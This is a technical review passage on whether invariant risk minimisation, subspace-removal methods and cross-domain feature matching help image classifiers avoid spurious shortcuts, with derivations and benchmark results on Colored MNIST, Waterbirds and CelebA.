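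Jeon and colleagues trained over 100,000 models with 26 algorithms. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little difference. A model that improved under one kind of shift also tended to improve under the others. This conflicts with SubpopBench and OoD-Bench, which found gains confined to certain kinds of shift. The choice of algorithms may partly explain the disagreement, since Jeon and colleagues included general image augmentations, which did best overall, and large pretrained models.

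*ODP-Bench* (2025) instead tests methods for predicting how well a model will do on shifted data. These methods failed on subpopulation shift datasets with a strong spurious correlation. To check whether subpopulation shift alone caused the failure, the study also applied the methods to each class of PACS separately, which creates subpopulations without such a correlation. The predicted and actual rankings of models then agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The failure therefore seems to come from the spurious correlation, so these methods would give practitioners the least warning on data like Waterbirds.

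## Does training for an invariant predictor remove the shortcut?

Training for an invariant predictor can remove a shortcut if the shortcut's reliability clearly varies between training domains while the label proportions stay the same. Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits, meets both conditions. Waterbirds and CelebA are much less favourable, and the best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), has not reliably beaten ordinary training on them.

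### The two-level problem and its gradient penalty

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, divide a model into a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that uses the extracted features. With $R_e$ as the expected loss in domain $e$, the IRM problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

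The outer problem is to find features and a classifier with a low total loss. The inner problems, one per domain, require the result to be an invariant predictor. With the usual losses, the best classifier outputs the average label for each feature value, so the constraint means that each feature value must have the same label probabilities in every domain where it occurs.

This problem is hard to solve directly, because every change to the features also changes the best classifier in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. An obvious candidate is the distance between $w$ and each domain's best classifier, but it behaves badly. If the network shrinks a spurious feature to a hundredth of its size, a domain's best classifier makes the feature's weight a hundred times larger to compensate. The penalty can then grow as the network comes closer to ignoring the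 feature. They use a gradient instead, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The first term is the ordinary loss. The gradient in the second term is the rate at which the loss in domain $e$ would change if every prediction were scaled up slightly. It is positive when the predictions are too confident in that domain, negative when they are not confident enough, and zero when no small rescaling would help. Squaring stops overconfidence in one domain from cancelling underconfidence in another, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

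The method assumes that the average label, given the features that cause it, is the same in every domain, though other parts of the data may change. The spurious correlation must also vary between domains, so two random halves of a dataset are not suitable domains. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance of interest, as dividing Waterbirds by background does.

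### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test IRM. They label the digits 0–4 as 0 and the digits 5–9 as 1, then flip the label at random for 25% of images, so digit shape predicts the final label with 75% accuracy in every domain. They then colour each image red or green so that the colour matches the final label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

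When a classifier can use both cues, the most accurate one on the pooled training data also predicts from colour alone. Colour is right 85% of the time in that data, so it favours its label by odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 to 1. Shape favours its label by 3 to 1. When the two cues indicate different labels, colour's label is still more likely by 1.9 to 1. A classifier that always predicts colour's label scores 10% on the test set.

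Giving more weight to one training domain does not help, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both. Minimising the loss of the worse domain does not help either, since Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the domain losses. Minimising the worst loss would help if each group defined by label and colour were a domain, as in Group DRO on Waterbirds.

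A small calculation shows how the IRM penalty separates the cues. Write the label and both cues as +1 or −1, use half the squared error as the loss, and consider predictors that multiply one cue by a constant $c$. The gradient in domain $e$ is $c(c - m_e)$, where $m_e$ is twice the cue's accuracy minus 1. The values of $m_e$ are 0.6 and 0.8 for colour, and 0.5 in both domains for shape. Choosing $c$ to minimise the total loss gives these results:

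| Predictor | Loss, domain 1 | Loss, domain 2 | Gradients | Sum of squared gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.325 | 0.185 | +0.07 and −0.07 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The colour predictor is too confident in the first domain and not confident enough in the second. But its total loss is 0.24 lower than the shape predictor's, so training favours shape over the colour shortcut only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds 0.24/0.0098, or about 24.

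The table compares the two simple rules with the networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Classifier | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 85 | 10 |
| Shape rule | 75 | 75 |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Network trained with IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

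IRM raised test accuracy by about 50 points. Accuracy was still six points below that of a network given no colour information, so the IRM-trained network probably still relied somewhat on colour.

This dataset favours IRM in several ways. It has only one spurious feature, the accuracy of that feature differs by ten points between the training domains, and each domain has the same label proportions. The random label flips are also essential, because without them shape would be 100% accurate and a classifier would gain nothing by using colour.

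### More spurious features need more domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse data with many spurious features. In their model, the label $y$ is +1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. The core features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$ follow normal distributions:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

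The values of $\eta$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every domain, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The classifier's input $x$ mixes the two kinds of feature.

With linear mixing and unlimited data from each domain, IRM finds the best core-feature classifier if there are more training domains than spurious dimensions. With fewer domains, its solution relies on spurious features, because a predictor that uses only those features can satisfy the constraint with a lower training loss than the best core-feature classifier.

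The problem can arise with only two spurious features and two training domains. Suppose both features have a variance of 1, and their means for the positive class are 3 and 1 in the first domain and 1 and 3 in the second. Each feature's relation to the label changes between domains, but their sum has a mean of 4 and a variance of 2 in both, so it passes the test for invariance. The sign of the sum predicts the label with 99.8% accuracy, while a core feature with mean 1 and variance 1 is only 84% accurate. Training with IRM would therefore select the sum, which would almost always be wrong in a domain where both means changed sign. Adding a third training domain with means of 2 and 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there is 3.

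Arjovsky and colleagues' linear guarantee also requires more domains as the number of features grows, although two domains were enough in their Colored MNIST experiment. For Waterbirds, two domains would satisfy Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition only if the background occupied a single dimension. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, and nothing ensures that it represents backgrounds in just one dimension.

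With non-linear features, a model can look invariant on the training data but behave differently in other domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly minimises the penalised objective and nearly matches the best core-feature classifier on the training distribution, yet its predictions match ERM's on nearly all examples in a test domain whose spurious features have sufficiently different means. If the spurious correlation is reversed in that domain, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. Their results extend to several alternatives to IRM, including V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between domains.

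This non-linear result is a bigger problem for domain generalisation than for group shift, because it depends on test examples far from the training data. In Waterbirds, by contrast, every group occurs in training, although the smallest has only 56 images.

### A zero penalty does not guarantee invariance

The practical penalty checks only whether scaling all predictions by the same factor would reduce the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that a predictor can pass this check in every domain while still using the spurious feature.

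The example is a simplified Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the label with 90% accuracy in every domain. Colour predicts it with 80% accuracy in the first training domain, 75% in the second and 10% in the test domain. The table gives the probability that the label matches the shape when shape and colour agree and when they disagree. The last row shows the outputs, converted into probabilities, of the predictor with the lowest training loss among those with zero penalty.

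| | Shape and colour agree | Shape and colour disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 97.3% | 69.2% |
| Training domain 2 | 96.4% | 75.0% |
| Test domain | 50.0% | 98.8% |
| Zero-penalty predictor | 97.8% | 64.7% |

In both training domains, this predictor is slightly too confident when the cues agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling up every output would correct the underconfidence but worsen the overconfidence. These effects cancel, so the gradient with respect to the scale is zero in both domains. A truly invariant predictor would ignore colour and give 90% in both columns, but have a higher training loss.

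In the test domain, the zero-penalty predictor has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues show that adding more training domains, even infinitely many, does not solve the problem. In this example, however, the failure affects confidence but not accuracy, because all three predictors choose the label that matches the shape and so are 90% accurate in the test domain.

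A predictor that is invariant for the underlying distributions may also not look invariant in finite samples, because chance differences between domains produce non-zero gradients. Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling for this reason. The small groups in Waterbirds make such differences likely.

### Unequal label proportions break the invariance of core features

Both Colored MNIST and Rosenfeld and colleagues' model keep the label proportions equal across domains. Waterbirds does not when it is divided by background, which is why the imperfect bird detector failed the test for invariance. The best prediction from the core features in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model shows the cause:

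$$\log \frac{P(y=+1 \mid z_c)}{P(y=-1 \mid z_c)} = \frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

The first term is the evidence from the core features, and the second depends only on the label proportions. If $\eta$ differs between domains, the best classifier on these features also differs.

CXRMultisite is a realistic case, because pneumonia is far more common in its MIMIC-CXR images (13%) than in its CheXpert images (0.2%). Suppose that a sign of disease appears in 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, in both sources. Seeing the sign multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9:

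| | Odds before | Odds after | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.15 | 1.34 | 57% |
| CheXpert | 0.002 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Either source, after balancing labels | 1 | 9 | 90% |

IRM would penalise the use of this sign as if it were a spurious feature. It would not penalise a sign that was always correct, because such a sign would imply the same label with certainty in both sources.

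Balancing the labels within each domain, by weighting or resampling, gives the sign the same meaning in both domains. When each domain is one value of the spurious attribute, this balancing alone breaks the spurious correlation, so IRM adds little. If each domain contains all the groups, as in Colored MNIST, the correlation can remain after balancing and differ in strength between domains, which the penalty can detect.

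Balancing does not correct differences in the core features. If one hospital saw more advanced cases, the sign might appear in 98% of its pneumonia X-rays, and how strongly the sign indicates pneumonia would still differ between the hospitals. Balancing would also give the 574 pneumonia images from CheXpert half the weight of that domain, so the estimates would be noisy. The classifier would also greatly overestimate the risk of pneumonia at both hospitals unless somebody adjusted its output for the local rate of disease.

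### Removing spurious directions from trained features

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (ISR) avoids the effect of label proportions by comparing domains within one class. It uses the linear form of Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, in which the input is $x = Az_c + Bz_e$ and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are the same in every domain. The version called ISR-Mean has four steps:

1. Choose one class and compute the mean of its examples in each domain. For the positive class, this mean is $A\mu_c + B\mu_e$.
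2. Subtract the average of these means. The core part $A\mu_c$ is the same in every domain, so only differences between the spurious parts remain.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the means vary most. These are the estimated spurious directions.
4. Remove those directions from every example and fit a linear classifier to what is left by ordinary training.

ISR-Mean needs at least one more domain than there are spurious dimensions, as IRM does. It avoids IRM's difficult optimisation problem because the principal components can be computed directly and the final classifier has a convex loss.

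The second version, ISR-Cov, compares covariances within a class. The covariance in domain $e$ is $\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top$, so the core part cancels when one domain's covariance is subtracted from another's:

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top$$

The spurious directions are those in which this difference is not zero. Two domains are enough for any number of spurious dimensions, provided that the variance of the spurious features differs between the domains. On synthetic data with five spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean needed six domains to match a classifier trained without the spurious correlation. ISR-Cov needed only two on data that met its assumption.

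Real images do not follow the linear model, so the study applies ISR to the features of a trained network and replaces the network's final classifier. Each value of the spurious attribute is a domain. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI have two domains each, so ISR-Mean can remove only one direction. For ISR-Cov, the researcher has to choose the number of directions.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Reweighting" gives more weight to small groups during training.

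| Dataset | Network trained with | Original | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9 ± 5.4 | 76.1 ± 1.1 | 82.5 ± 0.6 |
| | Reweighting | 87.7 ± 0.5 | 88.0 ± 0.4 | 88.7 ± 0.6 |
| | Group DRO | 90.8 ± 0.5 | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 91.0 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 55.4 ± 6.1 | 79.7 ± 5.0 |
| | Reweighting | 84.4 ± 1.7 | 90.1 ± 0.5 | 88.8 ± 0.6 |
| | Group DRO | 88.2 ± 1.7 | 91.0 ± 0.3 | 90.4 ± 0.4 |
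| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0 ± 1.7 | 72.6 ± 1.1 | 74.2 ± 2.6 |
| | Reweighting | 64.7 ± 0.3 | 67.9 ± 0.2 | 66.3 ± 2.5 |
| | Group DRO | 78.4 ± 0.9 | 79.0 ± 1.0 | 78.9 ± 0.8 |

ISR helps most when the network was trained with ERM. On CelebA, ISR-Cov raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy by 33 points but lowered its average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%. For networks trained with Group DRO, the changes on Waterbirds and MultiNLI are small enough to be noise.

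Reweighting alone is simpler than ISR, and in the table it did better than ERM followed by ISR on both image datasets, using the same attribute labels for the training images. On MultiNLI, ERM followed by ISR beat reweighting but not Group DRO. ISR is more attractive when annotations are scarce or retraining the network takes a lot of compute. With the background known for only 10% of the Waterbirds training images, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% accuracy on the worst group.

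Fitting a new final classifier can change accuracy even without removing any directions, so part of the gain might come from refitting. In one experiment on Waterbirds, using features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, ISR gave higher average and worst-group accuracy than an ordinary linear classifier fitted to the same features. This suggests that removing directions also contributes to the gain, at least for that network.

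The study also compares ISR with IRM on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST with 100 groups, where each digit usually has its own colour in training and a random colour at test time. Worst-group accuracy was zero for ERM and 8.3% for IRM. Applying a multi-class version of ISR raised these figures to 21.9% and 34.3% respectively, with standard deviations of 13.4 and 9.3 points. IRM used the colours as domains, so the digit proportions differed sharply between domains. The test may therefore understate how well IRM could do with better-chosen domains.

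### Label noise

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, ask whether invariant methods have an advantage when some training labels are wrong. They consider a linear classifier with enough features to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. It can do this by using the core features and memorising the exceptions, or by using the spurious features and memorising a different set of exceptions.

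Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $\gamma$ the share whose spurious feature matches the true label, and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels that are flipped. The core-feature classifier has to memorise $\varepsilon n$ examples. The spurious classifier has to memorise majority examples with flipped labels and minority examples with correct ones, which makes $\gamma\varepsilon n + (1-\gamma)(1-\varepsilon)n$. The difference is

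$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\varepsilon)$$

Waterbirds has 240 minority images, so without label noise a classifier that uses the background must memorise 240 more examples than one that uses the bird. With 10% label noise the difference falls to 192, so noise reduces the shortcut's disadvantage.

Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. Let $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$ be the weights that the two classifiers place on the core and spurious features, and let $C$ be the average cost of memorising one example. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious classifier is, with high probability, at least as small overall if

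$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\varepsilon)\,C$$

This condition is easier to meet with more noise or a stronger spurious correlation, and harder to meet with more data. In their simulations, adding noise raised error much more on the minority group than on the majority group.

IRM can resist memorisation because its penalty sometimes reverses the direction of training. For one example with label 1 and predicted log-odds $\phi$, Qiao and Low show that the IRM gradient equals the ERM gradient multiplied by

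$$1 + 2\lambda\phi\big[\sigma(\phi) + \phi\,\sigma(\phi)(1-\sigma(\phi)) - 1\big]$$

where $\sigma(\phi)$ is the predicted probability. With $\lambda = 100$, this factor is negative for probabilities between just over 50% and about 78%. In that range, training makes the model less confident in the given label, which creates a barrier to memorising it. The formula is exact only for a domain with one example, because the actual penalty squares an average over the whole domain.

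The results on Colored MNIST fit this account. With little added noise, ERM did about as well as the other methods. As noise increased, IRM and V-REx did clearly better. After long training with 25% noise, ERM and Group DRO showed severe memorisation of the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx did not.

Qiao and Low then tested the methods on Waterbirds and CelebA in two arrangements. In the standard one, each of the four groups is a domain, and ERM gives the groups equal weight. Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ instead have two domains, and the second has twice as many minority examples as the first. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, without noise and with 10% of training labels flipped. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples.

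| Method | Waterbirds+: clean | Noisy | Waterbirds: clean | Noisy | CelebA+: clean | Noisy | CelebA: clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 64.6 | 86.7 | 61.4 | 71.7 | 65.4 | 88.1 | 63.1 |
| Mixup | 79.8 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 56.9 | 71.1 | 64.6 | 86.9 | 61.7 |
| Group DRO | 82.6 | 65.6 | 84.9 | 61.9 | 71.9 | 61.7 | 87.6 | 63.0 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 63.3 | 87.0 | 58.8 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 88.0 | 59.3 |
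| V-REx | 78.3 | 66.6 | 87.4 | 59.2 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 89.3 | 60.2 |

IRM loses its advantage on noisy data here, scoring lower than ERM in all four noisy columns. The standard arrangement is a poor test of invariance because every domain contains only one label. Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ are fairer tests. IRM's only clear lead over ERM is 3.7 points on clean CelebA+, where its own results varied by 4.3 points. It also rarely matched ERM on four classic domain generalisation datasets with added noise.

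Qiao and Low offer three explanations. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise wrong labels. The spurious feature may also be no easier to learn than the core feature, since recognising a person's gender may be harder than recognising blond hair. Finally, the domains may be too similar. Based on the group counts, the accuracy of the background rule differs by about three points between the two Waterbirds+ domains, though Qiao and Low put the difference below two. In Colored MNIST, the difference for colour is ten points.

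Qiao and Low also tried only 20 combinations of settings per method, and their Group DRO scores are well below those of Sagawa and colleagues. Better tuning might therefore improve IRM, but it might improve ERM too.

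## Does matching features across domains help minority groups?

Matching features across domains makes sense when every domain has the same mix of labels, but domains built from group data usually do not. Results on such data are mixed. In SubpopBench, one matching method raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points on Waterbirds and lowered it by 38 points on CelebA. The standard objection to matching, that label proportions differ between domains, implies more harm on Waterbirds than on CelebA.

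### Three penalties

If a network's features have the same distribution in every domain, they carry no information about the domain, and a classifier that uses them cannot depend on the domain. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) introduced an algorithm that transforms the inputs to make the domains as similar as possible while preserving the relation between input and label. Later deep-learning methods train a network to minimise the classification loss plus a weight $\gamma$ times a measure of the difference between domains.

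CORAL compares means and covariances. For two domains with mean feature vectors $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariance matrices $C_1, C_2$, its penalty is

$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \|C_1 - C_2\|_F^2$$

where the second term sums the squared differences between corresponding entries of the matrices. (Whitening, a related technique, standardises features without comparing domains.)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences that means and covariances miss. It uses a kernel $k(z, z')$, a measure of similarity between two feature vectors. A Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The penalty is

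$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_1, z_1') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_2, z_2') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_1, z_2)$$

where $z_1$ and $z_1'$ are features of two random images from the first domain, and $z_2$ and $z_2'$ of two from the second. The first two terms are average similarities within a domain, and the last involves the average similarity between domains. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

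DANN replaces the fixed measure with an adversary $D$ that tries to identify the domain:

$$\min_{\Phi, w}\; \max_{D}\; \Big[ R(w \circ \Phi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{dom}}(D \circ \Phi) \Big]$$

$R$ is the classification loss, and $L_{\text{dom}}$ is the adversary's loss, which the feature extractor $\Phi$ is trained to increase. If the features match perfectly across domains, the adversary's best prediction is each domain's share of the data, which for Waterbirds is 74% land and 26% water.

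### The cost of matching when label rates differ

Suppose that a classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate $r$ in two domains, as it must if the features have identical distributions. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true shares of positive labels. In either domain, $r - p_d$ equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. The error rate $\varepsilon_d$ is the sum of those shares, so it is at least $|r - p_d|$. Adding the two domains gives

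$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \;\ge\; |r - p_1| + |r - p_2| \;\ge\; |p_1 - p_2|$$

In CelebA, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so if a classifier predicts "blond" at the same rate for both, its error rates on women and men must sum to at least 22 points. If it made no mistakes on the men, it would call only 2% of the women blond and miss at least nine in ten blond women. In Waterbirds, 85.2% of the birds over water and 1.6% of those over land are waterbirds, so the error rates over water and land must sum to at least 83.6 points if the classifier predicts "waterbird" at the same rate for both.

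The argument also limits worst-group accuracy. Let $p_1$ be the larger rate and suppose that accuracy is at least $a$ in every group. Then at least $a p_1$ of the first domain receives a positive prediction, and at least $a(1 - p_2)$ of the second receives a negative one. Hence $r \ge a p_1$ and $1 - r \ge a(1 - p_2)$, and adding these inequalities gives

$$a \;\le\; \frac{1}{1 + p_1 - p_2}$$

The limit is 82% for CelebA and 54% for Waterbirds. Changing the group proportions at test time does not raise either limit, because accuracy within a group does not depend on how common the group is.

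A network can get around the limit under CORAL, since two different distributions can share a mean and a covariance. For example, a feature could equal 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, then be standardised within each background to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. CORAL's penalty on this feature is zero, yet its sign still separates waterbirds from landbirds. Over land, waterbirds have the value 7.9 and landbirds −0.13, while over water the values are 0.42 and −2.4. The network would have to recognise the background to compute this feature, so it would satisfy the penalty without ignoring the background. Both MMD with a Gaussian kernel and DANN with a strong adversary would detect the difference between the two backgrounds' distributions.

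### MMD in SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues tested MMD with the attribute known for every training image. The table lists worst-group accuracy (%) alongside the limit for exactly matched predictions. The gap on MetaShift follows from the correlation of 0.41 between the dataset's label and attribute.

| Dataset | Gap in label rates | Limit if predictions match | ERM | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84 points | 54 | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 83.9 ± 1.4 |
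| MetaShift | 41 points | 71 | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 85.9 ± 0.7 |
| CelebA | 22 points | 82 | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 24.4 ± 2.0 |

MMD did worst on the dataset with the smallest gap, where the bound implies the least harm. On the other two datasets it did better than the bound allows, so it cannot have equalised predictions across backgrounds. A network with at least 83.9% accuracy in every Waterbirds group would answer "waterbird" for at least 71% of the training birds over water and at most 17% of those over land.

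On CelebA, the main change with MMD was that the network classified far fewer people as blond. MMD's average accuracy was 92.5%, close to ERM's 95.1%, but its balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, was 74.3%, compared with 93.4% for ERM. These figures imply that MMD correctly classified about half of the blond people, while ERM correctly classified about nine in ten. However, the network's score for "blond" was still higher for a randomly chosen blond person than for a randomly chosen non-blond person 96.0% of the time, compared with 98.4% for ERM. The scores therefore still contained much of the evidence about hair colour, and a lower threshold for answering "blond" might have recovered some of the lost balanced accuracy.

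The effect of matching could depend on how the domains are defined. The benchmark's description of MMD does not state whether they are attribute values or whole groups, but the ImageNetBG result suggests attribute values. That dataset has no labelled attribute, so its groups would be its nine classes, and matching features across them would work directly against classification. Yet MMD's average accuracy was 88.2%, almost the same as ERM's 88.4%, as one would expect if all the images formed a single domain and the penalty did not apply. Exact matching across all four Waterbirds groups would also limit worst-group accuracy to 50%, so defining domains as groups would make the score of 83.9% even harder to explain.

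The weight of the penalty does not explain the different results on Waterbirds and CelebA either. Its default was 1, and Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings with weights between 0.1 and 10. For the results above, they chose the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set, so poor model selection cannot account for the 24.4% on CelebA. They may have selected a weak penalty for Waterbirds, but they searched the same range of weights for CelebA.

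A rough calculation suggests that the same penalty weight should have done more damage on Waterbirds than on CelebA. Suppose that the features take one value for each label and that the two values have zero similarity under the kernel. The MMD formula then reduces to $2(p_1 - p_2)^2$, which is 1.40 for Waterbirds and 0.10 for CelebA. If the network discarded all information about the label, the penalty would vanish and the classification loss would rise to 0.54 on Waterbirds and 0.42 on CelebA. Discarding the bird type should therefore lower the total loss at a weight of 1, while discarding hair colour should lower it only at weights above about 4. A kernel on another scale would change these thresholds but not their order.

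Several other explanations are possible, and the benchmark does not separate them:

- **Class imbalance.** If the penalty weakens the features in general, predictions may drift towards the more common label. MMD also lowered worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, from 63.7% to 54.5%, where under a fifth of the comments are toxic. It raised accuracy slightly on MultiNLI and MetaShift, whose classes are nearly equal in size. But only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and accuracy there rose.
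- **Entangled features.** A bird and its pasted background occupy separate parts of the image. Hair supplies evidence about both hair colour and gender, so removing the evidence of gender may also remove some that the classifier needs.
- **Length of training.** Yang and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps on CelebA and 5,000 on Waterbirds, which gave the penalty six times as many updates in which to act.

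The gain on Waterbirds may also be smaller than 15 points, because in the same paper's comparison of pretrained networks, ERM reached 76.5% with a ResNet pretrained on the standard ImageNet data. Simple reweighting, which needs no more annotation than MMD, reached 86.9%.

### Matching to an unlabelled minority group

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests the conflict more directly. It studies domain adaptation, where, unlike in domain generalisation, training uses unlabelled images from the target domain. The labelled source domain contains the three larger groups, and the target contains only the smallest group, which is 56 waterbirds over land or 1,387 blond men.

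The table gives accuracy on that group in per cent. MK-MMD combines several kernels, and CDAN is a version of DANN whose adversary also receives the classifier's predictions.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 35.5 ± 0.6 |
| CORAL | 50.9 ± 2.9 | 31.7 ± 1.9 |
| MK-MMD | 45.1 ± 1.2 | 27.7 ± 2.9 |
| CDAN | 46.2 ± 1.8 | 24.6 ± 1.5 |
| DANN | 35.8 ± 4.5 | 23.5 ± 2.1 |
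| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.3 ± 2.1 | 85.0 ± 4.1 |

All four matching methods did worse than ERM, except for a small gain by CORAL on Waterbirds that is within the noise. Here the bound fits the results. Every target image is labelled waterbird in Waterbirds and blond in CelebA, but only 22% and about 14% of the source images have those labels. A classifier that was always right on the source and predicted each label equally often in both domains would therefore be right on only 22% of the Waterbirds target and about 14% of the CelebA target. DANN's accuracy lies between those figures and ERM's, as partial matching would produce.

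Kim and colleagues give a different reason: matching tends to align the spurious attributes instead of the core features. Their experiments on handwritten and photographed digits suggest that label proportions matter too. The target sample had 100 unlabelled images of each digit, and DANN and CORAL beat ERM on all three pairs of datasets. CORAL raised accuracy from 63.4% to 90.4% when the source was MNIST and the target was USPS, both handwritten. MK-MMD did not improve on ERM for any pair, so label proportions alone may not explain its poor results on CelebA.

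The paper's own method, which does not match features, draws ten random subsamples of the source, treats each as a separate source, and fits a classifier to each. A weighted mixture of these classifiers provisionally labels the target images. Training then minimises the loss under the least favourable combination of weights and small changes to the target features, within set limits.

Kim and colleagues' scores depend partly on target labels, because they tuned every method on ten labelled target images per class. When they tuned their own method without target labels, its accuracy fell to 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA, still far above the matching methods. More seriously, these figures are not worst-group accuracies across all four groups, since a classifier that always predicted "waterbird" would score 100% on the Waterbirds target. On Colored MNIST, where ERM scored 0.9%, their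 method reached only 7.5%.

### Matching within each class

A natural repair is to compare features only between images with the same label. With MMD, the penalty becomes

$$\sum_y \text{MMD}^2\big(\Phi(x) \mid y, \text{domain 1};\;\; \Phi(x) \mid y, \text{domain 2}\big)$$

Matching features within each class does not penalise a feature that identifies waterbirds perfectly, because that feature has the same value for all waterbirds. If the features match within each class, the predictions match too, and a waterbird over land is as likely to be classified correctly as one over water. The overall rates of positive predictions can still differ between domains, so the bound no longer applies. However, accuracy could be equal but low, because a network could also reduce the penalty by doing worse on the larger group.

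A random batch of 108 images, the default size in SubpopBench, contains on average 1.3 waterbirds over land or 0.9 blond men, so a researcher would have to oversample these groups. Matching within classes also assumes that a class's core features look alike in every domain.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, also compare examples within a class but avoid that assumption. Instead of matching one domain to another, they train two sets of features, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, and make them independent of each other within each class and domain. $\Phi$ should capture the core features and $\Psi$ the spurious ones, and only $\Phi$ is in use at test time. The objective averages four terms over the training domains:

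$$\alpha L_{\Phi} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\Phi \oplus \Psi} + \lambda L_{\text{IRM}} + \beta L_{\text{CI}}$$

$L_\Phi$ is the loss of a classifier that uses $\Phi$ alone. $L_{\Phi \oplus \Psi}$ is the loss when each domain has its own classifier on both sets of features, which encourages them to capture everything useful between them. $L_{\text{IRM}}$ is a gradient penalty like IRM's, and $L_{\text{CI}}$ measures dependence within each class:

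$$L_{\text{CI}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{k=1}^{C} \frac{1}{n_k^2}\, \text{trace}(K_\Phi H K_\Psi H)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $n_k$ the number of examples in class $k$. The matrices $K_\Phi$ and $K_\Psi$ hold the similarity of every pair of examples under each set of features, and $H$ centres them. The trace is large when pairs that are similar under $\Phi$ also tend to be similar under $\Psi$.

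Salaudeen and Koyejo prove that invariance and an independence condition together recover all the core features and no spurious ones. They assume that the core features cause the label, that the label influences the spurious features, and that the causal mechanisms are the same in every domain. Invariance keeps the spurious features out of $\Phi$, but an invariant classifier may still miss some of the core features. The independence condition forces $\Phi$ to include them.

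Like IRM, TCRI needs domains in which the spurious correlation differs in strength. If each background is a domain, the background passes the invariance test and, because it is constant within each domain, also meets the independence condition.

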